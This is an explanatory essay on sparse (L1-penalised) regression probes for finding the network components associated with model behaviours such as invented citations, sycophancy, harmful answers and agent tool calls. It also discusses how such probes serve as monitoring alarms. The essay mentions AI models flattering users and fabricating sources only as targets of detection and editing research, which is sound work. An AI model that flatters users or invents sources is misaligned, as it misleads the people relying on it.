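# Sparse regression for locating the model components behind a behaviour, and why prediction is not causal responsibility

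## What sparse regression on a network's activity is meant to find

Sparse regression on a network's activity is a statistical method for finding which internal parts of a trained neural network are associated with a particular behaviour, such as inventing a citation or flattering the user. Researchers run the network many times, recording whether the behaviour occurred on each run and how active thousands of internal parts were. They then fit a regression that predicts the behaviour from that activity, with a penalty that drops most of the parts from the prediction and leaves a short list. Showing that the network produces the behaviour in the listed parts requires evidence that the regression does not provide.

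### Components, activations and timesteps

A neural network computes in layers, each of which takes in numbers and passes new numbers on. Most current language models are transformers, and a transformer layer has two halves. One half is a set of attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another. BERT, an older language model that researchers still use for experiments, has 144 heads, twelve in each of its twelve layers. The other half is a set of neurons, each of which computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a fixed non-linear function to the result. Both halves add their output to a running list of numbers called the residual stream. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) describes this stream as the channel through which layers communicate. A layer's state is the contents of the stream after that layer, and each number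 in the state is one dimension.

A component is any internal part of a network that a researcher can measure and alter. It can be a neuron, an attention head, a dimension of a layer's state, or a sparse-autoencoder latent. An activation is the number or vector that a component produces on a given input at a given point in the computation. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks an activation vector into many learned features, called latents, only a few of which are active at once.

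Papers use the word "neuron" differently. In *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT*, Blicharz and Grunwald (2026) searched BERT for the components that distinguish machine-written from human-written text. They recorded 768 dimensions of the state after each of the 12 layers and call all 9,216 neurons. Other researchers keep the word for the units that apply the non-linear function. The distinction matters because the function acts on each of those units separately. Gurnee and colleagues argue that this makes a single unit more likely to mean something by itself than a single dimension of the residual stream, where they see no reason to expect a few dimensions to be enough. Blicharz and Grunwald answer that earlier work on BERT found individual dimensions that do carry a signal of their own.

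Each run contains many timesteps, the points at which a component can be active. A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and every component produces an activation at every token position. A diffusion model, a common kind of image generator, starts from random noise and removes some of it at each of a series of denoising steps. The same network runs at every step, so each component has at least one activation per step. In an agent, a model receives a situation, chooses an action such as running a program, receives the result and chooses again. Its timesteps are those decisions, although a single decision may take hundreds of tokens. The largest model that Gurnee and colleagues examined has about 524,000 neurons, so a 200-token answer yields about 105 million neuron activations.

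### The probe and the penalty

A probe is a simple model that researchers train to predict a label from a network's activations. The label may describe the input, as in most of the work of Gurnee and colleagues, who probed for more than 100 properties such as the language of a text or the tense of a verb. It may also describe what the network did. The usual probe for a yes-or-no label is logistic regression, which multiplies each activation by a coefficient, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

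$$P(\text{behaviour}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \dots + \beta_p x_p)}}$$

Here $x_1$ to $x_p$ are the activations of the $p$ components, $\beta_1$ to $\beta_p$ are their coefficients, and $\beta_0$ is a constant. For example, with a single component, a coefficient of 2 and a constant of −1, an activation of 0 gives a total of −1 and a predicted probability of 0.27, while an activation of 1 gives a total of 1 and a probability of 0.73. Fitting the probe means choosing the coefficients that make the recorded labels as probable as possible.

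This fails when there are more components than recorded runs. Suppose a researcher has two runs and three components. On the run with the behaviour the activations are 1, 1 and 0; on the run without it they are 0, 0 and 1. A probe can tell the runs apart using only the first component, only the second, only the third with a negative coefficient, or any blend of these, and the data give no reason to prefer one. The data don't determine the size of the coefficients either. Once a probe separates the runs, multiplying its constant and coefficients by ten moves the predicted probabilities closer to 1 and 0, and doing so again moves them closer still. Lewis and Battey state the general result in *On inference in high-dimensional logistic regression models with separated data*: when a linear rule separates the two classes perfectly, the best-fitting coefficients do not exist. With at least as many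 components as runs, and barring exact coincidences in the data, some linear rule will separate any labelling, even one made by tossing a coin, so a perfect fit to the recorded runs is no evidence that the probe's components are related to the behaviour.

An L1 penalty adds a term to the loss proportional to the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. This keeps the coefficients finite. A component gets a coefficient of exactly zero if including it would reduce the prediction error by less than it would increase the penalty. The components with non-zero coefficients are the selected set. For text by GPT-4, each of Blicharz and Grunwald's fits kept about 74 of the 9,216 dimensions.

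Part of the case for sparse regression is what the textbook *Statistical Learning with Sparsity* calls the "bet on sparsity". If only a few of the candidates matter, a penalised fit can estimate their coefficients from modest data, and if a great many matter, no method will do well anyway. This is a good reason to try the method first, but not to believe that a network produces a given behaviour with few components, because the penalty would produce a short list in either case.

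### From clinical data to neural networks

*Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso* (Tibshirani, 1996) introduced the Lasso, which is linear regression with an L1 penalty. People now also use the name loosely for L1-penalised logistic regression. Tibshirani wanted better predictions and models that a person could interpret. The standard techniques at the time were subset selection and ridge regression. Subset selection keeps some predictors and discards the rest, but a small change in the data can greatly change which ones it keeps. Ridge regression, which penalises squared coefficients, is more stable but sets none of them to zero. The Lasso was an attempt to combine the stability of ridge regression with subset selection's ability to discard predictors.

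One of Tibshirani's examples shows both the method's appeal and a weakness. From eight clinical measures of men with prostate cancer, the Lasso kept three as predictors of a protein level in the blood: tumour volume, prostate weight, and whether the cancer had invaded the seminal vesicles. Tibshirani then re-estimated the coefficients on 200 resampled versions of the data. For prostate weight, the central 90% of the estimates included zero, so its selection was uncertain even with only eight candidates.

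Biologists soon had problems with thousands of variables. *A simple and efficient algorithm for gene selection using sparse logistic regression* (Shevade and Keerthi, 2003) applied the idea to genes. *Statistical Learning with Sparsity* gives a similar example, with measurements of 4,718 genes in 349 patients, each with one of 15 types of cancer. The penalised model used 254 genes and classified about 90% of patients correctly under cross-validation, which scores a model on patients left out of the fit. A standard classifier using every gene did slightly worse, at 87%. The penalised model's score is an excellent result for a diagnostic test, whether or not any of the 254 genes helps cause a cancer.

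Brain imaging poses a similar problem. In *Sparse logistic regression for whole brain classification of fMRI data*, Ryali, Supekar and colleagues (2010) had more brain regions than observations, and combined the L1 penalty with a penalty on squared coefficients. *Analyzing Neuroimaging Data Through Recurrent Deep Learning Models* describes a "whole-brain lasso" in which every voxel (a small cube of brain volume) has its own coefficient and the L1 penalty sets many of these to zero.

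*What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (2018) trained a logistic regression on the activations of artificial networks that process language, and used its coefficients to find the neurons most relevant to a linguistic property. It used the combined penalty, known as the elastic net, because some properties were expected to depend on a few focused neurons and others on a spread-out group. *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) applied the approach to pre-trained models. It also checked the ranking by masking all but the top-ranked or all but the bottom-ranked neurons and comparing the classifier's accuracy. Gurnee and colleagues later ran sparse probes on seven language models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Papers from 2026 have applied the method to models' behaviour. For example, *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) fits L1-penalised probes for repetition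 and for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear.

### Three claims about a selected set

Researchers may use a selected set to support any of three claims, and each needs evidence of its own:

- The detection claim: the selected set predicts the behaviour on new data.
- The causal claim: altering the selected set changes the behaviour more than altering comparable components does.
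- The unique-localisation claim: the behaviour depends on these components and not equally on others.

A car's low-fuel lamp and fuel pump show how the claims differ. When the lamp has been on for an hour of driving, the engine is likely to stop soon, so the lamp supports a good detection claim. The causal claim fails for the lamp, because removing the bulb would not keep the engine running. The empty tank causes both the lamp to light and the engine to stop. The causal claim holds for the fuel pump, because disconnecting it stops the engine, while disconnecting the radio does nothing. But disconnecting the ignition would also stop the engine, so the test does not support the further claim that the running of the engine is located in the pump.

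Causal responsibility, in this sense, is a matter of what happens under intervention. To intervene is to change a component's activation while the network runs. The intervention effect is the change in the behaviour that follows:

$$\text{effect} = P(\text{behaviour} \mid \text{component altered}) - P(\text{behaviour} \mid \text{component left alone})$$

The measured effect of altering a component's activation means little unless the researcher states how they altered it, at which timesteps, and on which inputs. Ablation replaces the activation with zero or its average, while activation patching replaces it with the activation from another run.

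Suppose a model invents a source on 40 of 100 questions, but on only 22 of the 100 when a researcher sets one selected component to zero at every token. This drop of 18 percentage points supports the claim that the component contributes to the behaviour if zeroing similar, unselected components from the same layer changes the rate by at most two points. If zeroing those components also lowers the rate by 18 points, the drop comes from disturbing the layer at all, and the selected component is not special.

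A component can predict a behaviour well but have little effect on it. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that are active almost only on French text. In their smallest model, fixing one such neuron at zero raised the model's prediction error on French by 8% on average. In the largest model, ablating one neuron raised it by only 0.2%. The error on other kinds of text barely changed, so the effect is specific to French.

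It also matters which output the researcher measures. Blicharz and Grunwald patched selected activations from machine-written texts into the recorded activations of human-written ones, and found that this flipped the classification 10 to 16 times as often as patching random sets of the same size. The classification came from a separate probe, because they did not train BERT itself to classify texts as human- or machine-written. Their experiment therefore shows which activations change the probe's output, whereas the causal claim defined above is about the network's behaviour.

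### Who uses the results

*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2014) contrasts a surgeon, who must know where a brain function originates before removing tissue, with someone using a brain–computer interface to communicate with a paralysed patient. The interface must decode the patient's mental state reliably, but it can use any signal that works.

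A company that wants an alarm when its model is about to invent a source only needs components that predict the behaviour, provided that it tests the alarm on new data resembling the data it will monitor. Blicharz and Grunwald ran this kind of test by holding out whole families of text generators. On text from those families, a probe restricted to the selected dimensions kept 86–94% of the performance available from all 9,216. Using the components for monitoring is legitimate even if none of them causes the behaviour.

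Editing a model requires the causal claim. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* keeps the neurons with positive coefficients and then steers the model's behaviour by altering their activations. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026) likewise selects neurons whose activity is associated with fabricated references, keeps those with positive coefficients and intervenes on them. A positive coefficient means that the activation and the behaviour tend to occur together, given the other components in the probe. Only the intervention can show whether reducing the activation also reduces the behaviour. Editing does not require the unique-localisation claim, since one intervention that works is enough, but the editor does need to check that it leaves the model's other abilities intact.

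The most demanding use of sparse regression is explanation. The claim that a model produces a behaviour in certain components implies that it doesn't produce it elsewhere, which is hard to establish with this method for two reasons. First, networks often contain redundant components. Kadem and Zheng (2026) point out in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* that when two heads do the same job, removing either one has little effect but removing both has a large one. Second, adding a component that carries the same information as one already selected does not improve a sparse probe's predictions, so the probe may leave out important neurons, as Gurnee and colleagues warn. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* reports that 60.3% of the neurons it links to invented author names are in the middle layers, and that 66.7% of those it links to invented DOIs (the identifying codes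 of publications) are in the early layers. Those percentages describe the neurons that the regression selected. To show where a model fabricates each part of a citation, one would also have to alter the neurons that the regression passed over and find that the fabrication depends on them less.

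## Collecting labelled runs and recording components across layers and timesteps

A sparse regression starts from a table in which each row is one run, or one timestep of a run. Each column holds the activation of one component, except the last, which holds the label, 1 if the behaviour occurred and 0 if it did not. The sparsity penalty can reduce the number of columns the regression uses, but it can't correct for labels that describe the wrong thing or activations recorded at the wrong time.

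### Labelling the behaviour

A label should record what the model did, which is not always what it should have done. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026) studied two language models, GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 27B, as agents that can either answer directly or call an external tool such as a calculator. They fitted a probe to predict, before each step, whether the step required a tool, and took the labels from the correct next action in a published set of agent traces. When GPT-OSS carried out held-out tasks itself, it failed to call a tool on 34.2% of the steps that required one, so the labels for those steps don't match its behaviour. The probe flagged about 75.5% of these missed calls as requiring a tool, close to the 74% it flagged among all steps that required one in the main held-out test. Its output therefore seems to depend very little on whether the model goes on to call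 the tool. This makes the probe suitable for the missed-call alarm that Tatsat and Shater propose, but a researcher looking for the components behind the decision to call a tool would have to label each step by the model's own action.

Some behaviours can be labelled by an exact rule. For example, a program can look up whether a cited DOI exists. For flattery or harmful advice, researchers usually use a second language model as a judge, and its mistakes become errors in the labels. If the judge tends to mark long answers as flattering, the regression will select components that track length. Researchers can check for this by labelling a couple of hundred runs by hand, without looking at the judge's labels, and comparing the judge's error rates on long and short answers.

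Labelling the model's own outputs is expensive, so researchers sometimes borrow labels from an existing dataset of texts. Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, compared the two approaches on seven models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They trained small non-linear probes to predict whether the final answer would be harmful. They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random harmful case above a random harmless one, where 50% is chance. For Qwen3-14B, a probe trained on borrowed labels reached 95.9%, compared with 97.2% for one trained on the model's own labelled answers. For the two Gemma models, the gap was 10 to 12 points. Chrabąszcz and colleagues conclude that borrowed labels are nearly as good. But harmful answers presumably follow harmful requests most of the time, so a probe that only recognises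 harmful text would also score well. In the harder cases, where the written reasoning looked safe but the answer was harmful, the probes caught only about 40% at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

Long tasks are harder to label because a failed run may contain many good steps. Kaur, Padhi and colleagues (2026), in *From Actions to Understanding*, trained agents based on Llama-2-7B for two text-based environments, ScienceWorld (simple science experiments) and ALFWorld (household chores). They had the agent finish the task several times from each step and scored the step by the average final reward. For instance, a step scores 0.7 if seven of ten continuations succeed. They then compared each score with those of reference sets of successful and failed steps. A step counts as a success if its score is typical of the successful set and untypical of the failed set, with thresholds that limit each kind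 of labelling error to 10%. Steps that fit both sets or neither get no label, so the labelled steps are the clearer cases. The score also depends on how easy the task is, so a probe may learn to recognise easy tasks. The ScienceWorld results are consistent with this, since the probes were 100% accurate at step 2, the agent's first real action.

### Balanced classes and matched contrasts

If a behaviour occurs on 5% of runs, a probe that always predicts "no" is right 95% of the time. Researchers therefore collect similar numbers of runs with and without the behaviour, or use a score that weights both classes equally. Tatsat and Shater's second probe, which sorts tool calls into low, medium and high risk, was 90.3% accurate on GPT-OSS. But 876 of the 987 calls were low-risk, so always predicting "low" would have been 88.8% accurate. The probe identified 24 of the 42 medium-risk calls. However,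 a probe fitted to equal classes overestimates the probability of a rare behaviour, and its user must correct for this before setting an alarm threshold.

Balancing the classes does not remove other differences between them. Suppose a researcher collects 1,000 answers with an invented citation and 1,000 without, and 800 of the first group and 200 of the second are about medicine. A component that is active on all medical text and no other text will predict the label with 80% accuracy, even if it plays no part in citation. If the researcher resamples the answers so that medicine makes up half of each group, the component's accuracy falls to 50%. Differences in length, language or wording can also make an irrelevant component predictive.

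The labels of sparse-autoencoder latents can reveal such a problem. Of the five highest-ranked latents in Tatsat and Shater's GPT-OSS probe, four respond to numbers, numerical sequences or measurements, and the fifth responds to legal and formal language. Requests for calculations and market data contain many numbers and also require tools, so the probe may largely be detecting that kind of request.

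A similar doubt applies to *Unveiling and Mitigating Memorization in Text-to-image Diffusion Models through Cross Attention* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2024), which compared prompts that make Stable Diffusion reproduce a training image with 500 prompts that do not. The memorised prompts came from the model's training data, and ChatGPT wrote the other 500. A difference in the model's attention to the prompt could therefore come from memorisation or from who wrote the prompts.

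A matched contrast is the best protection against differences between prompts. The researcher runs each prompt many times with different random seeds, keeps the prompts that produce the behaviour only some of the time, and takes equal numbers of both outcomes from each. The two classes then have the same topics and prompt wording. *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?* (2026) uses a contrast of this kind for images. Its prompts leave an attribute unspecified, such as the colour in "a photo of flowers", and its probes predict which version the model produces. This method excludes prompts that always give the same outcome, so the results apply to cases where the model can produce either outcome.

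If the labelled runs can't be matched on suspected differences such as topic and length, the researcher can fit a classifier to those differences alone, then measure how much adding the activations improves its predictions.

### Choosing the unit and the measure

The unit determines how many columns there are and what the researcher can later alter. A neuron provides one number per timestep. An attention head produces a vector, often of 64 or 128 numbers, and the researcher must either reduce it to a single number, such as its norm, or give every entry its own column. A dimension of a layer's state is easy to record, but it contains the sum of everything earlier layers have added to it.

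Sparse-autoencoder latents are often easier to interpret than undecomposed layer states, but probes on them are somewhat less accurate. On the held-out agent steps, Tatsat and Shater's probes on latents were 75.3% accurate for GPT-OSS and 71.4% for Gemma, compared with 81.8% and 81.0% for probes on the layer states. An autoencoder reconstructs an activation vector imperfectly, and a probe on the latents cannot use the information they leave out.

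Each autoencoder also has its own list of latents. *TIDE* (Huang, Zhuo and colleagues, 2025) trains one autoencoder for each of an image generator's 28 layers, so latent 7 in one layer has no connection with latent 7 in the next. *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (2025) trains separate autoencoders for different denoising steps, so a researcher can't average latent 7 over time, because it is a different feature in each autoencoder. *SAeUron* (2025) avoids this problem by training one autoencoder on activations from every step. *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (2026) learns features from whole denoising runs, so each feature has its own course over time.

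The order of averaging and encoding also matters, because averaging first can hide a latent that is strongly active on one token. Tatsat and Shater averaged each layer's state over the last 32 tokens before an action, then passed the average through the autoencoder. Suppose a latent's activation is the amount by which a signal exceeds 1, and the signal over four tokens is 4, 0, 0 and 0. Encoding each token first gives activations of 3, 0, 0 and 0, which average to 0.75. Averaging first gives a signal of 1, so the latent's activation is zero.

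The simplest measure is the raw activation, but a large activation may have little influence on the rest of the network. A neuron's output is its activation multiplied by a fixed vector of weights. A neuron with an activation of 10 and a weight vector of length 0.01 adds a vector of length 0.1 to the residual stream, while one with an activation of 1 and a weight vector of length 2 adds twenty times as much. Some researchers therefore record each neuron's contribution as a share of the layer's total output, as in CETT, which the later case study of hallucination neurons explains. If the researcher rescales every column to the same spread before fitting, multiplying by the fixed length of the neuron's weights has no effect, and only dividing by the layer's total makes a difference. With or without rescaling, the measure does not show how the contribution affects the behaviour.

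### Turning layers and timesteps into columns

In a network with 34 layers of 10,240 neurons, recording one number per neuron gives 34 × 10,240 = 348,160 columns. Recording each neuron at 50 timesteps gives 17,408,000. With 2,000 runs, the smaller table has about 174 columns per run and the larger has about 8,704. At four bytes per number, the tables take up 2.8 and 139 gigabytes.

The larger table also contains more chance correlations with the label. If the columns were independent of each other and unrelated to the label, about 3 of the 348,160 columns in the smaller table would still have a correlation with it stronger than 0.1, positive or negative, compared with about 130 of the 17.4 million in the larger table.

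A timestep can be a column in the regression data only if it means the same thing in every run. Denoising steps qualify because step 7 of one image corresponds to step 7 of another. Token positions generally don't correspond across answers. The 57th token may be part of an author's name in one answer and a comma in the next, so researchers align answers by an event, such as the last token before a citation begins. An agent's decision steps are only partly comparable across runs. Runs also differ in length, and only those in which the agent had not finished earlier reach step 10.

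Researchers arrange the columns in four main ways. The counts below are for the example network, with three spans in the last row.

| Arrangement | Size | What it can locate | What it cannot locate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fit per layer and timestep | 1,700 fits of 10,240 columns | Layers and timesteps at which the behaviour is predictable | Whether one layer adds anything to the others |
| All columns in one fit | 17,408,000 columns | Single components at single timesteps | The right choice among near-copies |
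| Average over all timesteps | 348,160 columns | Components and layers | When a component matters |
| Average over chosen spans | 1,044,480 columns | Components and a rough period | The moment within a span, or anything outside the spans |

Kaur and colleagues fitted a separate probe for each layer and step, using the layer's state at the last token. They trained the ScienceWorld probes on about 277 trajectories, far fewer than the 4,096 dimensions in each state, so only the test results are informative. Test accuracy in the four layers they report was 83–100% on familiar kinds of task and 50–100% on new ones. In ALFWorld it was 60–95%, and for layer 24 it fell from 95% at step 2 to 60% at step 4, then rose to 85% at step 5.

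That dip is weak evidence of a real difference. Every ALFWorld accuracy is a multiple of 5%, which suggests 20 test cases per cell, and 15 correct out of 20 is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from 51% to 91%. Picking the best cell also inflates the reported accuracy. With 400 test runs and 1,700 independent probes that guess at random, the best would score about 58% by luck. A researcher should choose the cell on one set of runs and report its accuracy on another.

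Tatsat and Shater combined the latents of six layers of GPT-OSS, taken at a single point in time, and fitted a Lasso-type probe with 200 latents. Because all the layers are in one fit, the probe keeps a latent only if it improves on what the others predict. Adding timesteps to such a fit can cause overfitting without improving prediction, as Molinari, Nevali and colleagues (2025) found in *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA* when they gave their probes a window of past steps instead of a single one. Penalties that group columns, which the next section describes, can keep or drop all the timesteps of a component together.

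Averaging a neuron's activation over all timesteps can hide a brief difference between the classes. Suppose the activation fluctuates independently at each of 50 timesteps with a standard deviation of 1, and the behaviour raises it by 5 at one timestep only. The two classes are five standard deviations apart at that timestep but only 0.7 apart in the average, because the difference shrinks to 0.1 and the standard deviation to 0.14. Averaging helps when the difference is small and persistent. A rise of 0.3 at every timestep is hard to see at any one of them, but it separates the averages by 2.1 standard deviations.

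Ren and colleagues measured how widely the image model spreads its attention over the words of the prompt. The spread was narrower for memorised prompts than for others early in denoising, and wider later. Because the difference changes sign, averaging over all the steps would partly cancel it.

For text, pooling across tokens seems to be necessary. Chrabąszcz and colleagues obtained an average AUROC of 72.0% from the last token, 91.3% from the average over tokens and 92.5% from the maximum. The output of the last-token probe moved by 0.26 on average between one token and the next, on a scale from 0 to 1. A drawback of the maximum is that it tends to increase with the number of tokens. The largest of 100 random values with a standard deviation of 1 is about 2.5 on average, and the largest of 1,000 is about 3.2. If answers with the behaviour are longer, the maximum will therefore help to predict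 it even when the values are pure noise.

**Averaging over spans** of timesteps is a compromise that works well if the researcher knows roughly when the behaviour takes shape. *DifFRACT* (2026) cites earlier findings that Stable Diffusion settles the composition of an image in the first steps and its style in the middle ones. Huang and colleagues found an abrupt change in the activations around the step at which contours form. So a researcher studying missing objects might average over the early steps, and one studying style over the middle steps. The researcher needs to fix the spans before seeing which predicts best, or choose them on separate runs.

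### Mistakes peculiar to time

Activity recorded after a behaviour has begun may be a consequence of it. Once a model has written half of an invented reference, that text is part of its input, so components that respond to references become active and their activity predicts the label very well. The researcher should stop recording before the first token of the behaviour, as Tatsat and Shater did by cutting the context just before each action.

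Even a correct cut leaves clues in the earlier text. In one of Tatsat and Shater's traces, the user asks for a company's earnings schedule, and the predicted need for a tool falls from 0.63 to 0.16 to 0.04 over three successive steps. By then the context presumably contains the result of the first call. A classifier that reads only the text might do as well as one that reads the activations, and comparing the two would show what the activations add. Chrabąszcz and colleagues made a similar comparison by asking other language models to read the written reasoning and predict whether the answer would be harmful. These models scored between 66% and 88%, while the probes trained on the model's own answers scored between 93% and 97% when they used the maximum. The probes had the advantage of training on labelled examples for this task.

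Averaged over all 16 layers, Ren and colleagues' measure of attention separated memorised from other prompts best at the last denoising step, when the diffusion model is processing an almost finished picture and the copied image is already there. In the fourth and fifteenth layers, the measure separated them at the first step, when the model has only noise and the prompt. That early separation can't be a reaction to the copied image, although it could be a reaction to the wording of the prompt.

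Neighbouring timesteps are often nearly identical. Molinari and colleagues tested whether the activations of OpenVLA, a model that controls a robot arm from camera images and written instructions, predict what the scene will look like next. They used 400 episodes containing 66,931 steps. Since one movement barely changes the scene, a probe could predict the next image's representation almost perfectly by copying the present one, so they predicted the change in the representation instead. The best probes explained 9–18% of the variance in that change after one step and 52–67% after thirty.

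These probes are called Lasso regressions, but their penalty weights were between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸. Penalties this small probably removed few, if any, of the 4,096 dimensions, so the result is evidence about whole layers rather than a short list of components.

Near-copies are also common across denoising steps. *Three Creates All* (2026) tracked how each layer's features change during denoising and found that even in the deeper layers, 4 or 5 directions account for 90% of the variance. Fifty columns for one component in such a layer therefore hold far fewer than fifty independent pieces of information, and the regression's choice of step 12 over step 13 may be arbitrary.

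If rows are timesteps, all the rows from one run have to go in the same set, training or test. Forty runs of 50 timesteps make 2,000 rows but only 40 independent cases. Assigning rows at random gives almost every test row a close neighbour from the same run in the training set. A probe can then predict the label from features specific to that run, without having learnt anything about the behaviour. Molinari and colleagues split their data in time order, which keeps most neighbours together but can still divide an episode between the two sets. Tatsat and Shater grouped rows by trajectory to rebuild the context of each step, but do not say whether they kept trajectories whole when they split the data.

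Their test on a second benchmark, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, avoids this problem because it shares no trajectories with the training data. The GPT-OSS probe was correct on 87.7% of steps in this test and the Gemma probe on 77.7%. However, the error rates they report for the two models imply that about 88% of the steps required a tool, so always answering "tool needed" would have done as well as the GPT-OSS probe and better than the Gemma probe.

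### Where information is readable and where it arose

Suppose layer 5 writes a signal into the residual stream and no later layer alters it. The signal is then readable in the state after every layer from 5 to 34. A regression may select layer 23 because other signals interfere less there. Similarly, a decision made at one token can remain readable for hundreds of tokens. The selected layer and timestep therefore show where a probe can read the information, which may be far from where the network computed it. Recording what each layer adds to the stream, instead of the total after that layer, reduces the problem, although a later layer may also add a copy of what it has read.

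Tatsat and Shater found that 13 of the 20 highest-ranked latents in GPT-OSS were in layer 23, the last of the six layers they recorded, and none were in the first two recorded layers. They take this as a sign that the model encodes the decision late, close to the point of commitment. However, the residual stream accumulates the outputs of successive layers, so the same pattern could appear even if an early layer determined the decision.

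Tatsat and Shater also ran an ablation check, in which they set the top latents to zero on ten held-out steps per model and ran the probe again. In GPT-OSS, removing ten latents changed four of the ten predictions and moved the predicted probability by 0.43 on average. In Gemma, removing 200 latents changed only one prediction. Removing random latents had almost no effect. But, as in Blicharz and Grunwald's patching experiment, only the probe received the altered activations. Deleting a linear probe's heavily weighted inputs is bound to change its output, and random latents are likely to have zero weight or be inactive. Tatsat and Shater say that the check does not test control over the model's actions.

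Molinari and colleagues make a stronger claim, describing their comparison of probes as a way to establish a causal link between OpenVLA's computations and a model of the world. Probes on OpenVLA's activations, most of which also received the representation of the camera image, predicted the change in the scene better than probes on that representation alone. This shows that the layers make extra information readable, most clearly in the middle of the network. But Molinari and colleagues did not alter the network, so the comparison does not show whether OpenVLA uses that information to move the arm.

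Influence estimates can identify components that probes miss. *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* (2026) scored the components of an image generator for their influence on several attributes at denoising steps 6, 13 and 21. The neuron layers in the early blocks, especially the first, scored highly for every attribute at every step, while the other high-scoring components varied by attribute. A probe can easily miss an early block that influences every attribute, because the block's activity may not differ between images with and without a given attribute.

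Kaur and colleagues did alter a running model. They took the average difference between successful and failing states in ScienceWorld and added a small multiple of it to the agent's activations at step 3. Accuracy rose by 1.1%, compared with 2.8–6.8% for three more resource-intensive methods of improving the agent. They chose step 3 because successful and failing runs begin to diverge there, although their probes already separated the two at step 2. They intervened at no other step, so the gain does not show that step 3 matters more than the steps around it.

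## Fitting the L1-penalised model and choosing the penalty

With the table of activations and labels complete, the researcher fits the probe by minimising the sum of two quantities: the logistic loss, which grows as the predictions get worse, and the L1 penalty. Tibshirani, Bien and colleagues (2010), in *Strong Rules for Discarding Predictors in Lasso-type Problems*, write the sum as

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\right] + \lambda \sum_{j} |\beta_j|$$

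Here $y_i$ is 1 if run $i$ shows the behaviour and 0 if it does not, $p_i$ is the probe's predicted probability of the behaviour in that run, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. On a run with the behaviour, a prediction of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss and a prediction of 0.1 adds 2.30. The penalty does not include the constant $\beta_0$. The sum of the loss and the penalty is convex, so a solver can't get stuck at a local minimum that is worse than the global one.

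### Why some coefficients are exactly zero

Suppose a coefficient is at zero and raising it slightly would reduce the loss by 3 per unit. The L1 penalty grows by $\lambda$ per unit, however small the coefficient is. If $\lambda$ is 5, any move away from zero would raise the penalty by more than it lowers the loss, so the coefficient stays at exactly zero. If $\lambda$ is 2, the coefficient grows until raising it further would reduce the loss by only 2 per unit.

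A squared penalty, $\lambda\beta^2/2$, grows at a rate of $\lambda\beta$, which is zero when the coefficient is zero. The first small step adds almost nothing to the penalty, so the coefficient always moves away from zero. Even with $\lambda$ at 1,000, it would end up near 0.003. On a graph, the square is flat at zero, while the absolute value has a corner there.

The rate at which a component can reduce the loss has a simple formula. For each run, multiply the component's activation by the prediction error, then add up the results:

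$$s_j = \sum_{i=1}^{n} x_{ij}\,(y_i - p_i)$$

We call this quantity the component's score. Once the model is fitted, the score is exactly $\lambda$ for every component with a positive coefficient and $-\lambda$ for every component with a negative one. A component's coefficient stays at zero as long as its score is at most $\lambda$ in absolute value.

This condition also gives the penalty above which the probe selects nothing. If every coefficient is zero, the probe predicts the same probability for every run, namely $\bar{y}$, the share of runs that show the behaviour. The largest score at that point is

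$$\lambda_{\max} = \max_j \left|\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_{ij}\,(y_i - \bar{y})\right|$$

### Eight runs and two components

In this example, four of eight runs show the behaviour. Component A is +1 on those four and −1 on the rest. Component B equals A except on run 4.

| Runs | Behaviour | A | B | Error when λ = 4 | Error when λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | yes | +1 | +1 | +0.5 | +0.25 |
| 4 | yes | +1 | −1 | +0.5 | +0.25 |
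| 5 to 8 | no | −1 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.25 |

With nothing selected, the probe predicts 0.5 for every run. A's score is 8 × 0.5 = 4, and B's is 7 × 0.5 − 0.5 = 3. So $\lambda_{\max}$ is 4, and A enters when $\lambda$ falls below 4.

Once A has a coefficient $\beta_A$, every error has the size $1/(1+e^{\beta_A})$, and A's score is eight times that. Setting the score equal to $\lambda$ gives

$$\beta_A = \ln\left(\frac{8}{\lambda} - 1\right)$$

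At $\lambda = 2$ the coefficient is ln 3, about 1.10, and the probe predicts a probability of 0.75 for the runs with the behaviour and 0.25 for the others. As the penalty shrinks toward zero, the coefficient grows without limit, because A separates the classes perfectly.

B's coefficient is exactly zero for every $\lambda$, although B alone would classify seven of the eight runs correctly. Each error has size $\lambda/8$, and B has the right sign on seven runs and the wrong sign on one, so its score is $6\lambda/8$, which is below the $\lambda$ needed for a nonzero coefficient. If the penalty is instead the sum of the squared coefficients, A's coefficient is about 0.89 and B's is about 0.52.

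### Standardising the columns

The result depends on the units of the activations. Recording B as +2 and −2 instead of +1 and −1 doubles its starting score to 6, so B enters first. B is then the only component selected for every $\lambda$ between about 2.67 and 6, even though A is the better predictor. Researchers therefore usually standardise the columns first, subtracting each column's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. They should calculate both from the training runs alone.

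Standardising favours components that are rarely active, which matters for sparse-autoencoder latents. Suppose half of 2,000 runs show the behaviour, and a latent has an activation of 1 on 20 of the runs that show it and 0 on all other runs. Its starting score is 10 before standardising and about 100 after, so at $\lambda = 50$ it could enter at the start only if standardised. This suits a researcher looking for rare but reliable signals, but one who distrusts a pattern seen in 20 runs might leave the latents in their original units or drop those active on very few runs.

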